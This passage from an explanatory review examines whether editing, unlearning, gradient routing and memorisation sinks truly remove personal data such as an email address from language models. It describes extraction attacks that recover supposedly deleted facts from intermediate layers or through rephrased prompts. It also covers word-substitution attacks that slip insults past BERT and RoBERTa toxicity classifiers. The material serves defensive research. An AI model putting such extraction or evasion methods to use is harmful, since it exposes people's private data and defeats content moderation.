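Doubts about deletion are older than that. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, deleted single facts from GPT-J and Llama 2 with editing methods such as ROME, a forerunner of the one behind *Private Memorization Editing*. They counted a deletion as incomplete if an attacker could produce a short list of candidates that contained the right answer:

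attack success at B = share of deleted facts whose true answer is among B candidates

A list is often enough to do harm. An attacker can try each candidate as a password, or write to every address on the list. Patil and colleagues also consider the person who asked for the deletion, who might well object if a reliable method still listed their work address among 20 possibilities.

One attack used the logit lens to read candidate answers from the edited model's intermediate layers. For 38% of the facts, the deleted answer was among 20 candidates, and it could appear there even when the model's final probability for it was zero. A second attack used only the model's output. It sampled answers to automatically rephrased questions and recovered the deleted answer for 29% of the facts.

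Patil and colleagues then extended the edit to also remove the answer from the intermediate layers. This cut the success rate of the first attack from 38% to 2.4%, but the defences were less effective against attacks they were not designed for. Including rephrased questions in the edit did not stop the rephrasing attack unless the edit was strong enough to damage the model's other knowledge.

The 38% probably overstates the risk to Hanneke. The answer in the paper's illustration is "Spain", and 20 guesses cover a good share of the countries a model is likely to consider, but almost none of the possible combinations of a nickname and four digits. In Hanneke's case too, though, a final probability of zero reveals little about the information in the earlier layers.

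### Finding a fact did not show where to edit it

If an edit leaves traces of a fact, the natural remedy is to find where the model stores the fact and make the change there. This is the second claim for explanation methods as a privacy tool, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests it directly.

They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher adds random noise to the words that name the subject, so that the model can no longer answer. Then the researcher copies the original activations back in at one place and measures how much of the answer returns:

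tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_normal − p_noised)

For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring one layer's activations raised the probability to 0.462, that layer's tracing effect would be 0.5.

If a large tracing effect marked the place where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew, using ROME to replace each true answer with a false one. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Some layers were better places to edit, whatever the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

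Replacing a fact is a different task from deleting one, so the experiments also included lowering the probability of the true answer, three other variants of the task, and three more editing methods. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

One reason for the weak relationship may be that ROME's edits left little failure to predict. On average, they achieved 99% of the possible change at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do, and that an edit at one layer can override information that several other layers supply.

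An override of that kind only suppresses the original information. Even if a change at layer 6 outweighs what layer 16 adds to the residual stream, layer 16 still adds it. Hase and colleagues measured success by the model's output, so their experiment shows that localisation is a poor guide to changing that output. It does not show whether localisation would help to erase the information behind the original output.

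### Neurons that serve more than one text

Causal tracing finds layers, not neurons. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) compared five methods that find neurons, and created test cases in which they knew the correct neurons. They used models trained on older text and 156 sentences about things that became known in 2021, such as a new coronavirus variant. For each sentence, they chose a small random set of neurons and trained only their outgoing weights until the model had memorised the sentence. A good method should then identify those neurons.

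The second test used sequences that the models had memorised in ordinary training. It switched off the neurons that a method identified for one sequence and measured the damage to that sequence and to the other memorised ones. The table gives results for Pythia 6.9B, with each method identifying 0.5% of the neurons in each layer, compared with the 0.1% that held the sentence in the first test.

| Method | Injected neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target | Accuracy lost on other memorised texts |
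|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 82.3% | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Integrated gradients | 39.6% | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Random choice | 0.5% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

Wu and colleagues used integrated gradients scoring to suppress phone numbers in BERT. Hard Concrete learns which neurons to keep by switching many on and off together. This probably explains its lead, since neurons that matter little individually can matter a lot as a group.

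Localisation works to some degree, and far better than chance, but the method that removed the most also did the most damage to other memorised texts. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one postal address substantially lowered accuracy on other addresses. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether the method was imprecise or whether the model uses the same neurons for related texts. If it does, removing Hanneke's address will also partly remove other people's.

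The memorised text was also spread over many layers. Chang and colleagues removed much less of the target text when they switched off the same number of neurons in a single layer of GPT-2 XL instead of across 47 layers. The exception was a layer near the input, where switching off neurons damaged all the memorised texts.

### Unlearning in the wrong place

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about unlearning, which trains a model to lose chosen information instead of calculating a single edit. They tried to make two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, forget a tenth of a set of questions and answers about invented authors.

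They first tested three published localisation methods. Each picked the 10% of outgoing weight vectors in the feed-forward blocks that seemed most relevant to the authors, and unlearning could change only those vectors. A random 10% gave a better balance between forgetting and retaining in both models. In OLMo 2 7B, the random choice scored 0.582 on one measure, which runs from 0 to 1, and the best localisation method scored 0.542.

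Those methods may have picked the wrong weights. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues set up models in which they knew the right ones. They trained each model on the authors it should remember, then trained only a random 10% of its vectors on the authors it should later forget. Everything the model had learned about the second group was therefore due to changes in that 10%. They then ran the unlearning twice, once on only the correct vectors and once on only a different random 10%.

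Knowing the right vectors to edit did not measurably help. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, all 16 differences between the right and wrong vectors could easily have arisen by chance. In several cases the wrong vectors did slightly better.

Lee and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of weights has to change for unlearning to succeed. The result could also mean that the measures don't distinguish erasing data from suppressing it. In the second condition, unlearning was not allowed to change the vectors that held information about the authors. Whatever those vectors stored was still in the model, and unlearning changed other weights to counteract it. This is a clear case of suppression, yet it scored as well as changing the vectors that held the data.

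In a further experiment that supports this, the researchers trained the feed-forward blocks to give the same outputs as in a model that had never seen the authors. The wrong vectors could do this about as well as the right ones. Even a test of every layer's outputs might therefore fail to distinguish weights that no longer hold information from weights whose contribution other weights cancel.

### Writing personal data into known weights

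To check whether unlearning changes the weights that store someone's data, a researcher has to know which weights those are. In an ordinary model, the only way to find out is to use a localisation method, and the accuracy of these methods is in doubt. If the localisation method identifies different weights from the ones unlearning changed, either method could be wrong. Even if they agree, both may rely on the same mistaken assumption, such as that only feed-forward layers store facts.

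*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identifies vectors in the weights of two open models that seem to encode particular concepts. It reports that existing unlearning methods barely alter these vectors and mostly suppress them while the model runs. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. This is good evidence that the vectors matter, but it cannot show that the knowledge is stored only there. A broad concept may also have a more distinct location in the weights than one person's address does.

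LACUNA, a testbed released in July 2026, avoids this circularity by deciding in advance which weights will store the data. Its developers invented profiles of people, with details such as email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driving licence numbers. They divided the profiles into groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the model's weights, with no overlap between groups. They then further trained two open models, OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights and OLMo 3 with 7 billion. Each profile could change only its own group's weights, while ordinary text in the same batches continued to train the rest of the model.

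Neither model memorised the profiles well enough to be useful with 1% or 2% of the weights. With 5%, both did, though less well than models that could use all their weights.

The developers tested three existing unlearning methods. SimNPO trains the model to give the unwanted text a low probability, and weakens this training as the probability falls. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) ranked it first of eight methods. AlphaEdit rewrites a few feed-forward layers and is designed to leave other facts unchanged. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change. For comparison, they added OracleGrad, a simple method that raises the loss on the unwanted data and lowers it on the data to be kept. OracleGrad has the advantage of being given the right 5% to change, and it changes nothing else.

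### Scoring where the changes land

Each weight in LACUNA has three recorded values, from before the profiles went in, after they went in and after the unlearning. From these the developers calculated how strongly the unlearning had targeted that weight. The simplest score is the size of the change. Another measures how far the weight has returned to its original value:

reversal = (|change from learning| − |change still left|) / |change from learning|

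Suppose a weight starts at 0.20, rises to 0.26 as the model learns Hanneke's address and falls to 0.21 after unlearning. Unlearning reversed 0.05 of the 0.06 change, so the reversal score is about 0.83. A third kind of score compares each change with the change the same method causes in a model without profiles in those weights, to account for changes unrelated to the data.

Localisation precision is the AUROC of these scores, which is the probability that a random weight from the correct 5% scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. For each method, the developers reported whichever score gave the highest precision.

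The table shows the results for email addresses. The middle columns give the share of tokens in the removed addresses that the model still predicted correctly.

| Method | Tokens still correct, 1B | Tokens still correct, 7B | Precision, 1B | Precision, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 37.1% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 1.6% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 9.8% | 0.515 | 0.512 |
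| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.915 | 0.911 |

SimNPO made the model forget much of the data, but it changed the weights that stored the data hardly more than any others. MemFlex matched OracleGrad on the 7B model's output, although its precision in selecting those weights was exactly at chance level. A company that checked only the output would have rated MemFlex and OracleGrad equally.

OracleGrad's 0.915 is expected, because the method could not change any other weights. Its effect on the rest of the model is more informative. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the 7B model lost 1.5 points after OracleGrad and 28.8 after SimNPO. The 1B model lost 1.2 and 1.8 points, so OracleGrad's advantage there was small.

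MemFlex's apparent success at keeping other data also depends on the measure. With MemFlex, the 7B model's most probable token was still correct throughout the data it was supposed to keep, but the probability of the complete answers had fallen to almost zero, compared with nearly 100% for SimNPO and OracleGrad. Repeated sampling would therefore show damage that greedy decoding would not.

### Which data came back

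The developers then trained the edited models on the details of other invented people and counted how many of 100 supposedly forgotten profiles leaked at least once in 200 attempts. This tests whether the forgotten details resurface, since the new training text contained none of them.

Email addresses reappeared for a large share of the forgotten profiles after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, for fewer after SimNPO, and for the fewest after OracleGrad. MemFlex had therefore mostly hidden the addresses rather than erased them, even in the model whose output had looked as clean as OracleGrad's.

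The pattern did not hold for every kind of data. For phone numbers and driving licence numbers, SimNPO resisted resurfacing as well as OracleGrad did, although its changes were spread almost evenly over the whole model. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the 7B model. Evidently, an edit does not have to be precise to last. SimNPO may have changed so much of the network that the model could no longer produce the stored numbers, which would also fit its large drop in MMLU score.

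The few profiles that leaked after OracleGrad were mostly the same ones that leaked after SimNPO, and they were identical for licence numbers in one comparison. Some records may be harder to remove than others, whichever method is used. The 7B model leaked less than the 1B model for every kind of data, but the developers don't know whether larger models forget better or whether their test was too weak for the larger one.

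### Would knowing the place help?

LACUNA and the experiment by Lee and colleagues measured different things, though they seem to disagree about whether knowing the data's location helps. Lee and colleagues, who also knew where the data was, measured how well a model forgets some data and keeps the rest, and found that changing the wrong weights worked as well as changing the right ones. They did not retrain their models to see whether the data came back. LACUNA did, and that was the test in which OracleGrad stood out on email addresses. Both results would make sense if location matters little for stopping an output and more for preventing its return.

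The benefit of precise localisation is plausible but not established, because the comparison lacks a control. OracleGrad is given the right weights to change, but it also differs from SimNPO in its training objective and in the number of weights it may change. A fair comparison would apply OracleGrad's procedure to a wrong 5% of the weights, then retrain the model and test whether the data resurfaces. Neither study did both, since Lee and colleagues used a random control but did not retrain, and LACUNA only tested retraining.

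The scattered storage also puts some methods at a disadvantage. Every large module in a LACUNA model contains about the same share of the right weights, so choosing among modules doesn't help a method locate them. AlphaEdit changes only five layers, while the profiles are spread over every layer. The developers found that precision was no better when they measured it only within the parts each method can change. But AlphaEdit was built for facts stored by ordinary training, which may be arranged differently. When Chang and colleagues injected text into whole neurons, the best method found most of those neurons. LACUNA's low scores show that these unlearning methods don't target the right weights, but leave open whether an explanation method could find them.

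A more practical limit is that some methods did poorly when the details to forget and the details to keep were of the same kind. The developers therefore always used two different kinds, such as email addresses and phone numbers. Hanneke's case is harder because a company has to remove her private address but keep the choir's ticket address.

The largest uncertainty is whether an ordinary model stores a person's data in a specific place that an edit could target. In normal training, each of Hanneke's concert notices can adjust any weight in the network. Nothing confines her address to 5% of the weights, and the adjustments overlap with those from billions of other documents. Chang and colleagues found shared neurons and memorised text spread over many layers, which also suggests that storage is distributed. LACUNA accepts that storage in ordinary models may not be very local.

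Some researchers remain more hopeful about localisation. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that methods like causal tracing point to the wrong stage of the computation. A model first looks up a fact about a person, such as an athlete's sport, and later extracts the answer from the residual stream. Editing the extraction stage leaves the sport in the stream, where the model could still extract it another way, but editing the lookup stage should keep it from getting there. That would also explain why Patil and colleagues could read deleted answers from intermediate layers. *FaithUn* (2025) reports that updating only the neurons located by an explanation method gave more faithful forgetting, meaning that related facts disappeared and unrelated ones stayed. But it measured this by the models' answers to questions, and in Lee and colleagues' experiment such answers looked the same whether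 or not the stored data had been changed.

A company that edits Hanneke's address out of an ordinary model can therefore check that the model no longer gives it out, and can retrain a copy on other people's addresses to see whether hers returns. But it cannot check whether it changed the weights that hold her address, because nobody recorded which weights those are. LACUNA's developers suggest that it may be better to confine sensitive training data to known weights from the start.

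## Keeping personal data out of the weights during training

A company can leave a person's address out of the training data, so there is nothing to find or erase later. Alternatively, it could train on the address but decide beforehand which weights may store it, then delete those weights if the person complains. Both approaches depend on recognising personal data in the training text, and they differ mainly in what happens when the company misses some.

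### Filtering and removing duplicates

Filtering deletes documents, or parts of them, before training. A simple search pattern finds most email addresses, but it can't distinguish Hanneke's private address from the choir's ticket address, and it would miss a medical history. A classifier can recognise less regular text, but it may also discard a lot of harmless material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous text. It removed more than 8% of the training data, and only 44% of what it removed was hazardous. Probes like the ones Goodfire built for Rakuten could serve as a filter for personal data, though a small model trained for that task did about as well.

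Removing duplicates reduces how often the model sees the same text. Companies usually look for documents that are identical or nearly identical. That would leave one copy of the old members' list, but many of the concert notices would stay in because their dates and programmes differ, so Hanneke's address would still appear more than once.

Neither measure requires any knowledge of the model's internals. Their main drawback is timing, because a complaint that arrives after training means training again.

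### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a training method that masks gradient updates so that labelled text changes only a chosen part of the model. The developer decides in advance where the data goes instead of inspecting the finished model to find it, so this isn't strictly an explanation method. LACUNA used the same kind of masking to write invented profiles into known weights.

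In ordinary training, the procedure works backwards from the loss and calculates a gradient at each neuron, which determines how the weights feeding that neuron change. Gradient routing multiplies this gradient by a mask:

routed gradient = m × ordinary gradient

For labelled text, the mask m is 1 at the chosen neurons and 0 at the other neurons in the same layer, so the weights that feed those other neurons don't change. For all other text, m is 1 everywhere. The mask doesn't affect predictions, which still use the whole model.

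To remove a topic, Cloud and colleagues add new neurons to some layers and train the model from scratch, routing tokens labelled as part of that topic to the new neurons. For those tokens, they reduce the learning rate of the original neurons, sometimes below zero. A negative rate makes these neurons worse at predicting the text. After training, they delete the new neurons and train the model briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage. A company could label private email addresses in the same way and release the model without the neurons that learned them.

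One test of gradient routing used a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. The aim was to remove what the model had learned from stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the total. When all of these stories were labelled, filtering was the hardest method to reverse by retraining the model on 64 of them. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after the retraining. However, routing more text made the model worse at the other stories.

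Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled text makes the chosen neurons good at predicting a topic. These neurons also help predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the rest of the model to learn from. In another model, they routed only the token "California" to one position in the residual stream. The tokens most closely aligned with that position after training included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed.

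Absorption might be less useful for personal data. The chosen neurons could learn the general form of an email address from labelled examples, but other people's addresses don't help to predict the nickname and four digits in Hanneke's. If the company missed her address when labelling, other weights could still learn the part that identifies her.

The largest test used a model with 700 million weights and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the immediate damage wasn't specific to virology. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on web text. An increase of 0.18 makes the average token about 17% less probable, which is measurable but would do little to protect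 a memorised address.

### When labels are missing

Selective gradient masking, the version developed by Shilov and colleagues, applies the mask to the gradients of the weights themselves. In the earlier method, the outgoing weights of the masked neurons could still learn from labelled text. The new version sets some weights aside for the text to be removed, and treats three kinds of text differently:

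| Training text | Set-aside weights during prediction | Weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled for removal | On | Only the set-aside weights |
| Labelled as safe | Off | Only the other weights |
| No label | On | All weights |

Because the safe text trains the model with the set-aside weights off, the model learns to manage without them.

Shilov and colleagues trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without labels. After they deleted the weights set aside for Spanish, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the equivalent of about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the model. If they had filtered out the labelled Spanish before training instead, all of the unlabelled text would have leaked.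 Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million weights.

They then tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When they retrained the model on biology, it needed 350 steps to recover its knowledge of the subject, compared with 50 after a conventional unlearning method. Models trained on filtered data needed 325 steps when the filter removed only biology, and 350 when a stricter filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The method resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, and it kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter. It slowed learning of general text by 5 or 6%.

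*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests a related design, GRAM, in models with up to 5 billion weights. GRAM adds a small removable module for each sensitive subject to every feed-forward block. The researchers measured how much knowledge of a subject remained after removing its module as the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss on that subject. GRAM and filtering gave similar results with complete labels. When half of the labels were missing, this share was 60% for GRAM and 85% for filtering. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends routing to models trained with reinforcement learning.

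These tests are good evidence that routing can compensate for missing labels when the aim is to remove a broad subject. The result may not apply to personal data such as a person's address, which is a specific fact. A company that can label all the personal data would do better to leave it out of the training data.

### Memorisation sinks

Routing also has a problem with repeated text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) sent all repeated passages to one set of neurons, the memorisation neurons, and everything else to another, the general neurons. The model learned less well overall because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated passages. Deleting the memorisation neurons also made the model worse, because they had been active in every prediction and the general neurons had come to depend on them.

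Their alternative lets the general neurons learn from all text and adds a pool of neurons called sinks. Each passage has an identifier that determines which sinks are active, so the same sinks are active whenever the passage recurs. In their small experiments, 70% of the feed-forward neurons were general, and each passage used 30% of the sinks. After training, they switched off all the sinks.

The general neurons can still memorise in this design, but they train on every passage, so what they learn about one tends to fade as they learn from others. A passage's sink neurons are inactive during much of the training on other passages, so they keep more of what they learn. Once they predict the passage well, the loss on it is low and the general neurons have little left to learn from it.

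In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories. In the earlier example, Hanneke's address had a probability of 0.18 with her notices in the training text and one in 100 million without them. Closing half of the gap in loss would reduce the 0.18 to about one in 24,000. An attacker would then need about 54,000 samples, instead of twelve, for a 90% chance of seeing the address, so it would be much harder to extract but not erased.

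The method still worked when 10% of the repetitions had wrong identifiers, but it worked much less well at 50%. Using it requires knowing which passages are copies of each other, and a company that knows this can also delete the extra copies. Sinks are worth using when repetition teaches the model something useful. In the experiments, models with sinks predicted new stories at least as well as models trained without the repetition, but training on several copies of an old members' list has no such benefit.

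### One set of sinks per source

The same researchers later gave each source its own removable set of sinks in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026). They trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each feed-forward block had 500 general neurons and 8,000 sinks, and an article's title determined which 100 of those sinks the article used.

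To remove an article, the researchers ran the model with the sinks of the most similar other article in place of its own. The model then lost facts that appeared only in the removed article and kept those that also appeared elsewhere, closely matching a model retrained without it. Two conventional unlearning methods made the model lose both kinds of fact at about the same rate. In a separate test with the *Harry Potter* books, optimised prompts and further training on part of the text recovered the books no more easily than from a model that had never seen them. On four general tests, the model did as well as an ordinary one.

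This is the strongest evidence that planning for removal during training can work, and it comes closest to what Hanneke needs. But the method keeps information that several sources share. If each concert notice counts as its own source, her address may end up in the general neurons. To prevent this, the company would have to group all 30 documents as one source before training, so it would need to know beforehand that she might complain. Ghosal and colleagues consider removal requests that don't match a predefined source an open problem.

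Switching to other sinks also leaves the old ones in the weights, where anyone who has the model and the rule for choosing sinks could activate them again. The company could permanently set the old sinks to zero, but all the articles share one pool of sinks. Each request would delete one eightieth of the pool, chosen almost at random, so about 63% of the sinks would be gone after 80 requests. The main experiments tested only the reversible version.

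### Attribution as a way to choose what to drop

If Hanneke complains about an ordinary model, the company can drop the documents responsible and retrain. Attribution to training examples could help to find them. The gradient-based kind, known as influence functions, scores a document z by its estimated effect on some quantity f, such as the log probability of her address. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) gives the derivation, which leads to

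influence of z on f = −(gradient of f)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on z)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A document has a large positive influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the address more probable. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which isn't true of a language model, and H is far too large to calculate exactly.

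Attribution estimates also do not reliably predict the effects of retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting the documents. According to *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025), the computational demands of attribution remain an obstacle for larger models.

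*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant documents make attribution less accurate, and Hanneke's 30 documents are redundant. The paper also reports that BM25, an old method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, does better than gradient methods on some tests and worse on others. For an email address, the company should start with a text search, which finds every document that contains the exact string. Attribution might then find documents in which the address is written differently, such as with "at" instead of @.

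Using private records to select training data can itself expose those records. In *Curation Leaks* (2026), an attack on an attribution-based selection method identified all the target records, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

### How one removal can expose someone else

Even if the company drops the right documents, retraining can make other people's data easier to extract. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text with email addresses from Enron inserted once each. They gave the model 25,000 prompts and removed from the training text every address it produced. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL on the edited text and repeated the prompts.

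The new model no longer produced the removed addresses, but it produced some that the first model had not. It took four rounds of removal and retraining before the same prompts produced no more addresses. Removing a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance, the researchers trained five models on the unchanged text, and these produced fewer new addresses than the models trained after a removal.

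The newly exposed addresses had already been more probable than most under the first model. Borkar and colleagues suggest that the model had almost memorised them. If so, Hanneke's address could become extractable because a colleague had his removed. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes the same problem with two recent, quicker unlearning methods that adjust a trained model. In experiments with these methods, leakage increased for more than half of the remaining records.

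Adding personal data can have a similar effect. When Borkar and colleagues trained on all the addresses instead of a tenth of them, the model revealed more than seven times as many from that original tenth. Some addresses became extractable only later in training, after the model had seen similar text. For 177 such addresses, the researchers repeated the relevant stretch of training without text that overlapped with the names in them. They removed this text with a filter, without looking inside the model. After that, all but 10 of the addresses could not be extracted.

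A company that acts on Hanneke's request should therefore test the retrained model for everyone's data, including the data of people who never complained.

### Predicting what a model will memorise

A company can also try to identify risky records before training on them. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) did this for fine-tuning, where the training set is usually small enough to check. For each sequence, they measured how well it compresses, the probability the base model assigns to it, the size of its gradient and how much the loss falls after a single training step on it. They then used one fine-tuning run to train a classifier to learn which of these measurements predict memorisation.

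They then ranked a new training set, removed the riskiest 10% and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on the rest. The table shows the percentage of sequences the model memorised.

| Training text | Nothing removed | Random 10% removed | Riskiest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 3.72 | 3.65 | 1.87 |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.87 | 4.54 | 2.90 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
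| General web pages | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0 |

Perplexity on similar text rose by at most 1.6%, so the removal did little harm to the model's performance. However, the figures are totals, so they may not show whether a few records became extractable only because others were removed.

The gradients, the part of this method that uses the model's internals, improved the classifier only modestly. On the Enron emails, the classifier for Pythia 1.4B reached an AUROC of 0.970 using only the model's probabilities for the text, and 0.985 using all the features. On general web pages, the gradients raised the score from 0.962 to 0.997. In a test that kept duplicates in the data, compressibility and the number of copies alone gave about 0.95 on chatbot conversations and, for two of the three models, 0.88 on emails.

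For emails and conversations, counting duplicates probably achieves much of the benefit. The removal experiment compared the classifier only with random removal, so it doesn't show how much better the classifier is than ordinary deduplication.

### Secrets in prompts and responses

Fine-tuning a chatbot usually calculates the loss only on the response, but the prompt still influences what the model learns. To study this, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, planted invented four-digit codes in the training data. The code was always in the response, and the prompt showed it too, replaced it with the word "redacted" or gave it in an encoded form.

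Redacting a code from the training prompts but leaving it in the answers made a language model memorise it. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on customers' banking questions that included such codes, then tested it with the codes hidden. After a code had appeared 16 times in training with the prompt redacted, it typically ranked first among all 10,000 possibilities. When the training prompts showed the code, its rank was close to chance even after 64 appearances. The model trained with visible codes copied them from the prompt instead, and when researchers put a different code there, it copied the new one every time.

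The loss explains the difference. If the prompt contains the code, the model can predict the response by copying, so storing the code would not lower the loss further. When the code is hidden, the model can lower the loss only by associating it with the customer's name or other details. Results for codes in binary form, which the model could in principle convert, mostly fell between these two cases.

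Removing Hanneke's address from prompts but not from responses could therefore make matters worse, so a company should remove it from both. The number of times a string appears is also a poor guide by itself to how strongly the model memorises it. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the planted codes appeared four times, but reached the maximum of 13.29 when some of the others appeared more often. This fits the finding that adding other people's addresses makes existing ones easier to extract.

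### Leaving tokens out of the loss

A company can also keep a document in the training data but exclude some of its tokens from the loss, so that training never directly rewards the model for predicting them. Goldfish loss, which Borkar and colleagues contrast with their 2026 method, excludes some tokens throughout the training text, whether or not they are sensitive. This makes long passages harder to recite, because the model was never trained to predict some of their tokens.

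The protection is less certain for an email address because it is so short. If training leaves out a random quarter of the tokens in a notice, there is an 82% chance that it leaves out at least one of the six in Hanneke's address. But if it leaves out different tokens in each notice, the model will almost certainly train on every part of the address somewhere among the 30 notices. Even if training always left out one digit, an attacker would have only ten possibilities to try.

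Excluding every token of every private address would be better. The model could still learn from the rest of the concert notice, including the public fact that Hanneke directs the choir. This requires the same detector as filtering, but it doesn't require knowing where a model stores anything.

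## Locating the components behind a weakness

A weakness is an input pattern that reliably makes a model fail at a task it can otherwise do. Suppose the assistant in Hanneke's mail program moves abusive messages to a separate folder. If senders can regularly get an insult past it by changing one harmless word, the assistant has a weakness, even if nobody planted it. An inspector wants to find the part of the model that causes the failure and repair it.

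### Tracing a failure to attention heads

In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) proposed a three-step method and tried it on GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million weights and 144 attention heads.

The first step is to find the part of the model that performs a task. Their task was to complete three-letter acronyms, so after "The Chief Executive Officer (CE" the model should write "O". They measured its performance by

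margin = score of the correct letter − highest score of any other capital letter

They then patched each head in turn with its activations from a prompt that had a different third word. The margin fell most for heads 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10. Further experiments suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its first letter.

The next step is to generate inputs that break the task. The researchers took prompts that the model completed correctly and used gradients to search for third words that made it fail, until they had 1,000 failures. Words beginning with A and S were heavily overrepresented among these third words, so the weakness seemed to depend on the initial letter.

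In the last step, the researchers traced the failure to particular heads by measuring how much each head's output raised or lowered the margin on the failing prompts. All three heads pushed the model towards a wrong answer, but head 10.10 had a much larger effect than the other two. When the correct letter was A or S, it raised the score of Q.

García-Carrasco and colleagues studied a very small setting, one letter of invented acronyms in a model from 2019. They found where the wrong letter came from, but not why head 10.10 writes Q, and they did not test a repair. Switching off that head might not be a good repair, because the model also relies on it to complete acronyms correctly.

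### Switching off heads in toxicity classifiers

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tested a repair. They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, to recognise toxic text such as insults and hate speech. They trained one version of each on Jigsaw, which contains online comments written by people, and another on ToxiGen, which contains statements about minority groups generated by GPT-3. They then attacked the four classifiers by changing a few words in each text. In one case, replacing "observations" with "terms" caused a classifier to miss an insult. The attack succeeded on 33 to 69% of the texts, depending on the classifier.

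To find the heads involved, they set each head's output to zero and measured the loss on texts where the attack had succeeded. If the loss fell, the head had contributed to the failure. In the RoBERTa classifier for Jigsaw, switching off a single head raised accuracy on these texts from almost zero to about 70%. Switching off heads chosen using half of the attacked texts worked about equally well on the other half.

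The table compares switching off two heads with retraining the classifier on a mixture of ordinary and attacked texts.

| Classifier | Ordinary text, unchanged | Ordinary text, heads off | Attacked text, heads off | Ordinary text, retrained | Attacked text, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9% | 94.7% | 66.0% | 88.7% | 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5% | 93.9% | 73.1% | 83.6% | 59.1% |
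| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% | 81.4% | 29.1% | 82.9% | 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% | 85.5% | 29.8% | 86.5% | 58.9% |

On Jigsaw, switching off two heads looks like an almost free defence. But only 8% of the comments in that test were toxic. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga varied this share, the result for RoBERTa changed completely:

| Toxic share of the test | Accuracy lost on ordinary comments | Accuracy gained on attacked comments |
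|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 points | 87.1 points |
| 50% | 19.5 points | 48.6 points |
| 90% | 36.9 points | 9.9 points |

These gains are consistent with the edit correcting about 97% of the harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic, and almost none of the toxic comments that it had made look harmless. The gain would be 0.9 × 97, or about 87 points, when 10% of the comments are toxic, and 0.1 × 97, or about 10 points, when 90% are. By the same arithmetic, accuracy on ordinary toxic comments fell by about 41 points.

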